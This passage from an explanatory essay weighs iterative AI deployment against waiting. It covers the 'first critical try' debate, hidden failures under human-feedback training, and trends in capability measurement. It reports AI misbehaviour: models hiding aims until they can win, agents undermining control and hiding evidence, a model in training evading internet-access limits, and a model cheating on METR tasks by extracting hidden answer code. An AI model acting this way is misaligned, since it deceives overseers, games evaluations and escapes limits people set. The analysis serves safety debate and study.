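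OpenAI's statement says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that the company will prepare for dangers it has not yet seen in the real world, so it doesn't go as far as Brundage feared. But GPT-2 was a poor example of excessive caution. During the nine-month delay, researchers learned how convincing the model's writing was and how hard it was to detect.

### When early release pays

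A simple model can show when it makes sense to release a system early and learn from it. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the current system has a flaw that would also appear in a more powerful system later. If the developer releases the current system, it has a probability *d* of finding the flaw. There is then a probability *t* that the lesson transfers, so that the developer can prevent the flaw in the later system. The flaw would do harm *H* in the later system, and it does harm *h* now if the developer releases the current one. Early release pays if

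*q* × *d* × *t* × *H* > *q* × *h*.

Let *q* be 0.2, *d* be 0.7 and *H* be 100. The table gives the expected harm that release prevents later, then the expected harm it causes now.

| | Small present harm (*h* = 5) | Large present harm (*h* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons usually transfer (*t* = 0.8) | 11.2 against 1 | 11.2 against 10 |
| Lessons rarely transfer (*t* = 0.05) | 0.7 against 1 | 0.7 against 10 |

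Early release is clearly worthwhile when lessons usually transfer and present harm is small, but not when lessons rarely transfer, even if present harm is small. The chance of a flaw, *q*, doesn't affect the decision because it appears on both sides of the comparison. A developer that says its model is probably safe therefore hasn't shown that release is worthwhile, since it would also have nothing to learn from releasing a model with no flaw.

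The model also shows why a small release can be better than a large one. Suppose lessons usually transfer but present harm is large, so a full release has only a small net benefit. Releasing the system to a small group instead might cut present harm from 50 to 5, while lowering the chance of finding the flaw only from 0.7 to 0.4. The small release would then prevent 6.4 of expected later harm and cause 1 of expected present harm, raising the net benefit from 1.2 to 5.4.

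*d* should include only flaws that the developer wouldn't have found in the laboratory. If more testing would have found the flaw half the time anyway, release adds only 0.2 to the chance of finding it. In the most favourable case in the table, the benefit of release then falls from 11.2 to 3.2. Release is still worthwhile on balance, but by a much smaller margin.

Nobody knows the real values, and they probably change together. As AI becomes more capable, a flaw is likely to do more harm on release. If the flaw is a tendency to deceive, it may also become harder to find. The model also counts all harm equally, whoever suffers it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune that OpenAI was experimenting recklessly on the public. He objects partly because the people who bear the present harm haven't agreed to it, and a favourable total doesn't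 change that.

The model leaves out the benefits to users and the time society gains to adapt, both of which favour release. It also leaves out the effect of a release on the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz thinks the main effect of ChatGPT was a huge increase in spending on language models, and that this increase had little to do with whether AI progress is continuous. The extra money may have brought more powerful systems closer, leaving less time to apply the lessons of deployment.

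One could add this effect as a harm *c*, which occurs whether or not the model has a flaw. If *c* is 5, the total harm in the most favourable case rises from 1 to 6, which is still less than the benefit. But if the chance of a flaw is only 0.05, the benefit falls to 2.8, less than the total harm of 5.25. When release speeds up the whole industry, a model with few flaws can therefore be a worse candidate for early release than one with many, if the only aim is to learn from it.

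Competition can change the calculation the other way. When OpenAI decided to publish a larger version of GPT-2 in May 2019, it considered that many others could already build something similar. If a rival is about to release an equally capable system, a company prevents little immediate harm by withholding its own. But every company can reason this way about the others, and all may then release their systems sooner than any would have chosen to alone.

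## The case against relying on trial and error

The case for a release that does a little harm now but prevents much more later assumes that people will still be able to use what they learned. Critics of iterative deployment think that they won't be able to once AI is powerful enough. Some also doubt that developers will notice the failures that matter, or that a remedy for a weak system will work on a strong one.

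### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. A later edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, traces most of the danger to the "first critical try", his term for the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it weren't aligned. One of his examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.

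Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather information from weaker systems first, but he argues that they can't learn from the catastrophe itself. He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and that a textbook from the future might let them build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects alignment to have simple solutions, as some problems in neural networks did, but he doesn't expect anyone to find them in time. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated and fragile mathematical function called a sigmoid. Researchers eventually switched to a very simple function, which outputs a number unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better.

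Yudkowsky's argument requires only that failures change from recoverable to permanent at some point, even if capability never jumps. He and Soares can therefore say that their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Suppose a developer builds ten systems, each slightly more capable than the last. The first has a 40% chance of failing seriously, and the developer learns enough from each system to cut the chance by a quarter for the next. By the eighth system, the chance is down to about 5%. If people can recover from any failure, the policy has worked well. But if a serious failure in any of the last three systems would be permanent, the chance of a permanent failure is about 12%, even though capability rose evenly and every lesson carried over.

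The argument is less convincing if the harm from failures also rises gradually. An AI might kill thousands of people before it was stopped, and the survivors would learn a great deal from the disaster. Yudkowsky thinks such a warning is unlikely because he expects a misaligned AI to hide its aims until it is almost certain to win. But a less able AI might misjudge its chances and act too early. His case therefore depends partly on how good AI is at strategy and deception when it first becomes dangerous.

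Developers could try to avoid the critical try by building only weak systems. Yudkowsky replies that this wouldn't stop anyone else. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, but he gives no calculation for these figures. He concludes that somebody would have to use a powerful AI to prevent the others from building a dangerous one, and he thinks any AI capable of this would be dangerous if misaligned. He argues that even if all the major developers held back together, they would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. This part of his case depends on politics as much as on AI, because a government agreement that held for decades would give researchers much of the time he says they lack.

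### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Before any system is powerful enough to be a critical try, researchers can, for example, give a weak model a reason to lie, test which training methods make it honest, and try again if none work.

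In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mostly argues that lessons from trial and error won't transfer well. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill its operators and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope it still behaves well in dangerous ones. A more capable AI also has options that a weaker one never had. How a model behaved when it couldn't overpower its programmers is weak evidence of what it would do once it could. He adds that a first fix may seem to solve a problem that then returns in a more intelligent system.

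He also roughly estimates how many problems will appear late. He guesses that one problem, an AI behaving well in order to deceive its programmers, is about average in how early it appears. If so, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after this kind of deception does. One example is very little evidence for a proportion, but the estimate is a useful warning against taking early signs of deception as proof that developers have already seen the worst problems.

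Researchers could try to produce the later problems deliberately in weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, provided that they predict all the dangerous problems, manage to recreate them, and find solutions that still work in the more advanced systems. If there are ten such problems and researchers have an independent 90% chance of succeeding with each, they have only a 35% chance of succeeding with all ten. The odds would be much better if one method solved most of the problems together, so a general understanding of how AIs form their goals would be more useful than many separate fixes.

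*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a more hopeful approach based on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers would start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and reasonably corrigible in situations like its training, then try to make it fully corrigible through careful iteration. But the essay calls trying to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

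Christiano himself has become more worried about how soon the critical try might come. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He describes these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He worries partly that AI might soon take over AI research and improve too fast for safety work to keep up. He also notes that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He thinks recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical.

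Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks the company could significantly reduce it. These views are compatible with his reply to Yudkowsky, because developers can learn a great deal from experiments on weak systems and still run out of time or ignore the results.

### Failures that nobody sees

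Even plenty of time and unlimited retries won't help if developers can't tell that something has gone wrong. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is mainly about this problem. He argues that if developers can see problems and fix them, humanity will probably survive anyway, so safety research should concentrate on the cases where they can't. That is sensible advice about research priorities, but it doesn't show how likely those cases are.

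Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on the executive's dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to make the software fail silently. Customers have the same problems as before, but the executive no longer hears about them.

He thinks AI companies make this mistake when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The training rewards answers that look good to the raters, including bad answers whose faults they miss. This can happen even if the model is too weak to plan to deceive them.

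Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers and the raters recognise 80 of them as bad. Training then makes 60 of those 80 good and makes the other 20 merely look good. The model now gives 40 bad answers instead of 100, but the raters can't identify any of the 40, so the developer doesn't know which answers still need correcting.

Wentworth calls this method uniquely terrible, which seems too strong. Any training that rewards a model for passing a visible test can have the same effect, and the harm depends on how often training really fixes the problem. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the result, though this helps much less if they keep adjusting the training until the model passes those tests too.

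One objection is that humanity has survived even though large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time. Wentworth replies that the damage was limited because it was hard to wipe out humanity with only 20th-century human abilities. He doesn't expect that to remain true with advanced AI.

Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a home garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, but the owner would not have discovered the danger by further testing the generator as a power source.

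An AI could volunteer a warning, but people might not be able to check it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder by a strange process involving dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him the powder will explode, while another tells him the ritual lets the enemy see inside the lord's castle. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even if the two AIs debate. He could mix some powder himself, but then he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust.

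The harm from leaded petrol took a long time to show. The lead made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test couldn't have revealed what it did to people over decades. People eventually found out and phased it out, so trial and error worked, but very slowly and after great harm. The case is partly an argument for watching what happens after release. It counts most against the idea that a few uneventful months show a product is safe.

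Some goals have no clear result to learn from. In an example Wentworth takes from Christiano, an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, because it can see which messages change his mind. But it can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

Researchers can often redesign a problem to get more feedback, however. For example, they could give non-experts an AI's answers to difficult medical questions, then ask doctors whether the non-experts had spotted the mistakes. This would show how well people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. But this method only works while someone knows the right answer, so it becomes less useful as AI surpasses the best experts.

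### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

OpenAI's 2025 statement treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to learn from deployment. MIRI's response argues that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, companies should instead wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome.

The author adds that scientists can use theory and existing evidence to predict the result of an experiment, and needn't run it if they expect it to kill them. For example, many species of large animals died out around the time humans arrived in their regions, which is evidence that more intelligent species have a large advantage over less intelligent ones. Building a superintelligence and competing with it would test this further, but would be extremely foolish. The extinctions are good evidence that intelligence brings power, but they don't show that an AI would use its power against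 people, which depends on whether alignment fails.

The response also compares OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer, and to a 1997 Mobil advertisement that played up uncertainty about global warming. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers in 1954 already had figures on deaths, and nobody has similar figures for AI and extinction. But nobody could collect such figures in time to use them, so a company that demanded them first would never slow down.

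Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. OpenAI believes that increasingly capable AI can help align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven". The MIRI author points out that an AI capable enough to solve alignment might also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart, if at all, those two levels of capability are. A company that thinks its product could cause human extinction should therefore have to show that it won't.

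The author also accuses OpenAI of leaving out difficulties it has acknowledged before. The 2025 statement cites 2022 research in which AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. In 2023, OpenAI said that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its existing techniques wouldn't scale to superintelligence. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since AI-written criticism is meant to make people better supervisors. But success with summaries is weak evidence that the method will work when the AI understands far more than its supervisors do.

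If Yudkowsky is right that several groups would soon catch up with the leader, one company that waited alone would achieve little, so the case for waiting is much stronger for governments or for the industry as a whole. Companies could keep studying, and even selling, their existing systems while they delayed building more powerful ones. The MIRI author objects to the race towards superintelligence, and OpenAI could have gained much of what it learned from GPT-3 without such a race.

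### Robinson's resignation

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company manages risks from its most advanced models. He then resigned and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, published on 3 October 2026. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that the essay criticised OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment.

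According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Robinson argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". This is hard to dispute, because a company can learn from failures only if they happen. He cited two failures from 2026: an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and a later case in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access.

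Robinson's line that made the headlines was conditional: "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over". Globes' Hebrew account of the essay, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, explains that he was relying on Christiano's warning about an irreversible loss of control in the near future. A severe enough failure might leave no chance for further improvements. Someone who thinks such a failure is still decades away could accept Robinson's reasoning and keep using trial and error for now.

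Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking for two changes. AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. Before they build significantly more capable systems, they also need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

Nuclear plants use several layers of protection so that one broken part or one careless worker doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a million. But if the same flood can disable all of them, the third safeguard adds almost no protection.

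This approach could protect AI companies from their own mistakes, such as a wrongly configured monitor, but it is less reliable against a misaligned AI. A model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others for the same reason, whereas a reactor doesn't look for ways around its cooling system. This is probably why Robinson wants new science as well as methods borrowed from nuclear engineers.

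OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The company had recently paused some training while it strengthened safeguards, which gives its claim about pausing some support. But to stay within the limit of what it can safely manage, OpenAI has to know where that limit is before reaching it, and the failures Robinson cited suggest that it sometimes finds out afterwards.

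Another problem with Robinson's comparison is that the industries he holds up as an alternative to trial and error became safe partly through it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know about safety from disasters that killed thousands of people. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, and engineers changed their designs and procedures.

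Robinson can reply that even a terrible plane crash leaves investigators alive to study the wreckage and other aircraft to improve. His essay argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. The history of aviation supports learning from accidents as long as people can recover from them. It also suggests that the lessons should become requirements that later systems must meet before use, which is closer to what Robinson wants than to OpenAI's practice as he describes it.

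### Which premises each side needs

If people can always recover from failures, trial and error can work even when lessons from one AI system apply poorly to the next, because developers can study each new kind of failure and repair the system. But if a failure in the next system would be permanent, developers have to learn everything important from earlier systems. That requires dangerous tendencies to be visible in those systems and remedies to keep working as AI becomes more powerful.

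Supporters of iterative deployment can therefore defend it in two ways. OpenAI's answer to Robinson relies on failures being recoverable, since the company says it will hold back any model it can't safely manage. Christiano accepts that some failures would be permanent, so his hope for experiments depends on failures being visible and their lessons transferring.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that there will be a first critical try, but Yudkowsky also has to show that work on weaker systems will leave out something essential. Wentworth's argument requires hidden failures to last long enough to do permanent damage, since people can still correct a problem they discover late. Robinson's conclusion requires an irreversible failure to be possible soon.

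The MIRI author tries to avoid having to prove any of this by putting the burden of proof on the companies. That seems right for a system that could cause human extinction, but much less so for an ordinary chatbot that its developer can withdraw. However, a company may not know which kind of system it has built until it runs tests, and testing a powerful enough AI could itself be dangerous.

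## Do AI capabilities follow smooth trends?

If AI capabilities followed predictable trends, a company could prepare for a dangerous system before building it. Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes this is roughly possible. Yudkowsky thinks people usually find the right trend only in hindsight. Researchers can now check parts of both claims against several years of data on language models, though the answer depends heavily on what they measure.

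### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of "emergent" abilities, which smaller language models lack and larger ones have, and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, but accuracy rose steeply once the models reached about 13 billion parameters. More dangerous abilities might also appear with little warning if they emerge in the same way.

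Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparently sudden gains in ability often came from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct multiple-choice option above all the others. Neither gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the correct answers, the improvement was gradual. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

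Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 11% if *p* is 0.8, 35% if *p* is 0.9, and 90% if *p* is 0.99. The model's accuracy on each step rises by about the same amount both times, but its success rate on the whole task rises by 24 points and then by 55. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who tests only the whole task.

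Wei and colleagues had similarly noticed that, on several tasks, models were already giving the correct answer a higher probability while their accuracy was still no better than guessing. So the two groups disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes sudden rises in test scores much less mysterious, because they can happen without any sudden change inside the model.

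### Dangers that are all or nothing

That explanation is less reassuring about safety, because a smooth rise in skill can still produce a sudden rise in danger. Partial credit gives a better picture of a model's skill, but many real harms happen only if the model completes the whole task. A hacker who gets through nine of a company's ten defences hasn't stolen anything yet, and an unfinished pathogen infects nobody.

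The rise is steeper for longer tasks. If a task has 50 steps instead of ten, improving a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the whole task from about 0.5% to 61%.

Real tasks are easier than this if a model can notice its mistakes. Suppose it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, spots half of its errors and can retry those steps once. Its reliability at each step rises to 94.5%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 35% to 57%. Checking one's own work is useful for almost any long task, so a modest improvement in that skill could make many dangerous tasks feasible at around the same time.

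Harm can also begin before a model becomes reliable. A model that completes a cyberattack 11% of the time looks weak in a test, but ten independent attempts give it a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. DeepMind's plan relies partly on the assumption that the worst harms require reliable performance. That assumption seems reasonable where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up rare materials, but less reasonable where a failure costs a few dollars of computing time.

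Developers could apply Schaeffer and colleagues' argument by scoring each stage of an attack separately. A company that saw its model's reliability at each stage rise from 0.8 to 0.9 could prepare for what would happen at 0.99. But it would have to know which attack to test and what the stages are.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The smoothest measure of progress is probably how well a model predicts text, which is what it mainly learns to do in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

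*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model had assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token. If the loss is *L*, then e^(−*L*) is the (geometric) average probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on another task in the report, earlier models had got worse as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

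In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The table adds the average probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

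| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
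| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that he can't name |

The differences look small compared with the large changes in what the models could do. Confidence in the next piece of code rose by about ten percentage points between a chatbot and a system that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years.

Mathematics is the best example of a sudden result, because OpenAI had already been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, and that solutions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. An open problem is another all-or-nothing test, so these results don't show that the model's mathematical skill jumped. A company also trains only a limited number of models, so abilities that would have appeared at different points between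 two of them can all seem to arrive together.

Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this. Outsiders could hardly have done so, because OpenAI had kept the figures secret, but Pachocki's account suggests that the company's own researchers, who had the figures, couldn't either. This supports Yudkowsky's old complaint that the technology can improve smoothly without its abilities improving smoothly or predictably. It doesn't support his expectation of a large jump, because each of these models was only somewhat better at prediction than the last.

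### What the loss leaves out

OpenAI's loss has not fallen very smoothly. According to Mowshowitz, it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It began falling again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and dropped further with the company's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI automating the work.

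Models improved enormously between 2023 and late 2025, even though OpenAI's loss barely improved. Companies were training models to reason at length before answering, which makes them much more capable without improving how well they predict text. Pachocki lists this among the metric's limits, and Mowshowitz says a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture.

Some people thought that growth in pretraining had ended. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, describes reports that all three leading companies were disappointed by their latest large training runs. GPT-5 then used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described this as a pause, because companies needed time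 to build data centres and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, expected the growth to resume with GPT-6. They were right that pretraining would matter again. People who expected the recent lack of growth to continue were wrong, even though they were extrapolating from a trend, as believers in smooth trends recommend.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, especially since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. He also passes on a concern about tokens. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that changing only the size of a model's vocabulary can change its perplexity. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If its vocabulary divides the file into 1,000 tokens,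 the loss per token is 0.90. With a larger vocabulary that divides the file into 900 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the predictions are equally good. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for this, the later models would look slightly worse than they are, which could explain some of the flat stretch but not the fall in 2026.

This also makes it hard to compare companies, which use different vocabularies and training data. Microsoft's AI chief has made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, so it matters whether their scores are comparable. Mowshowitz thinks companies should publish their scores anyway, because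 changes within one family of models are informative even if scores can't be compared across families.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error left at that point. If the floor is 0.20, the first fall removed 10% and the second would remove 14%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so the curve could flatten while the consequences become more dramatic.

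### Epoch's index

Other measures from the same months of 2026 give different impressions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks on a single scale, so researchers can still compare models when older tests become too easy. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later Epoch analysis puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose at about 16 points a year between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so by this measure progress in 2026 roughly followed the existing steep trend.

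The exact scores change a little as Epoch updates the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, slightly behind Astra. In late November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two newer models had moved to the top of the index. A separate index from Artificial Analysis also showed a moderate step, with GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which was about two and a half months old (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

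A broad index can be smooth even if none of its parts are. Suppose forty tests each go from 0 to 100% in a single month, one after another. The average then rises by a steady 2.5 points a month for over three years, and no one could tell from it which test would jump next. Real benchmarks don't behave this neatly, but Lee's breakdown shows differences between fields that a single score leaves out. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

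The trend also depends on whether one counts models that the public can't use. METR studied progress inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with a model called Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Even so, outsiders who extrapolate from public models may misjudge how fast capabilities are advancing.

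### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model must figure out how unfamiliar game-like environments work. People can solve all of the environments. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 62.7% on 3 September.

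Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra's result came about three months sooner than a straight line through the two previous results would predict. That is tiny compared with the ten-year jumps AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology, but three months is a long time in an industry that releases new models this often.

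The same scores seem to rise steadily if one treats each as a chance of success and converts it to odds. The odds were 1 to 199 in March, about 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September. They multiplied by about 86 in the first four months and by about four in the next six weeks, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Someone who believes in continuity could call this a smooth trend, but there are only three points, from two companies, and nobody said in March that odds were the right thing to plot. The example therefore also illustrates Yudkowsky's point that people find such curves afterwards.

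The result also depends on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness that used features designed by OpenAI. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one may be more relevant for assessing danger, because it shows how much ability a test can miss with the wrong harness.

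### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon had been doubling every three to four months, and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours. In May, METR said it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the collection, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so the result is partly a guess.

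When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers treated its attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's skill at the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have done better without cheating than a failure implies.

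METR added much longer tasks in November. Its update is aptly titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures closely fit the earlier trend, since starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every four months gives about 40 hours by September.

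The trend looks much less impressive for work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but have no equally quick way to check a choice of research direction.

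In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the headline trend is misleading for this reason. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies. The length of task that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. Hong's results support Naam's view of how capable models are now. Her team at Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard the team expects of an employee.

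Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can replace someone for a week. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, since staff may give better models harder and messier work, which would keep the success rate down. His point also matters less for dangers that resemble METR's tasks, such as breaking into a computer, which is closer to a programming problem with a checkable answer than to choosing a research direction.

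### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano chose to forecast AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because their views led to different predictions about it. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022. The main question was whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under roughly the contest's conditions. Christiano gave this a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

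AI reached the gold standard at the last opportunity, in July 2025. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, with the Olympiad's graders marking its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, with former medallists marking the answers. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the main question, though Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem.

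The result should change people's minds only a little. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was about twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had considered their views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. Both thought a gold medal was unlikely, so if no AI had won one, the same person's confidence in Christiano's view should have risen only from 50% to about 52%.

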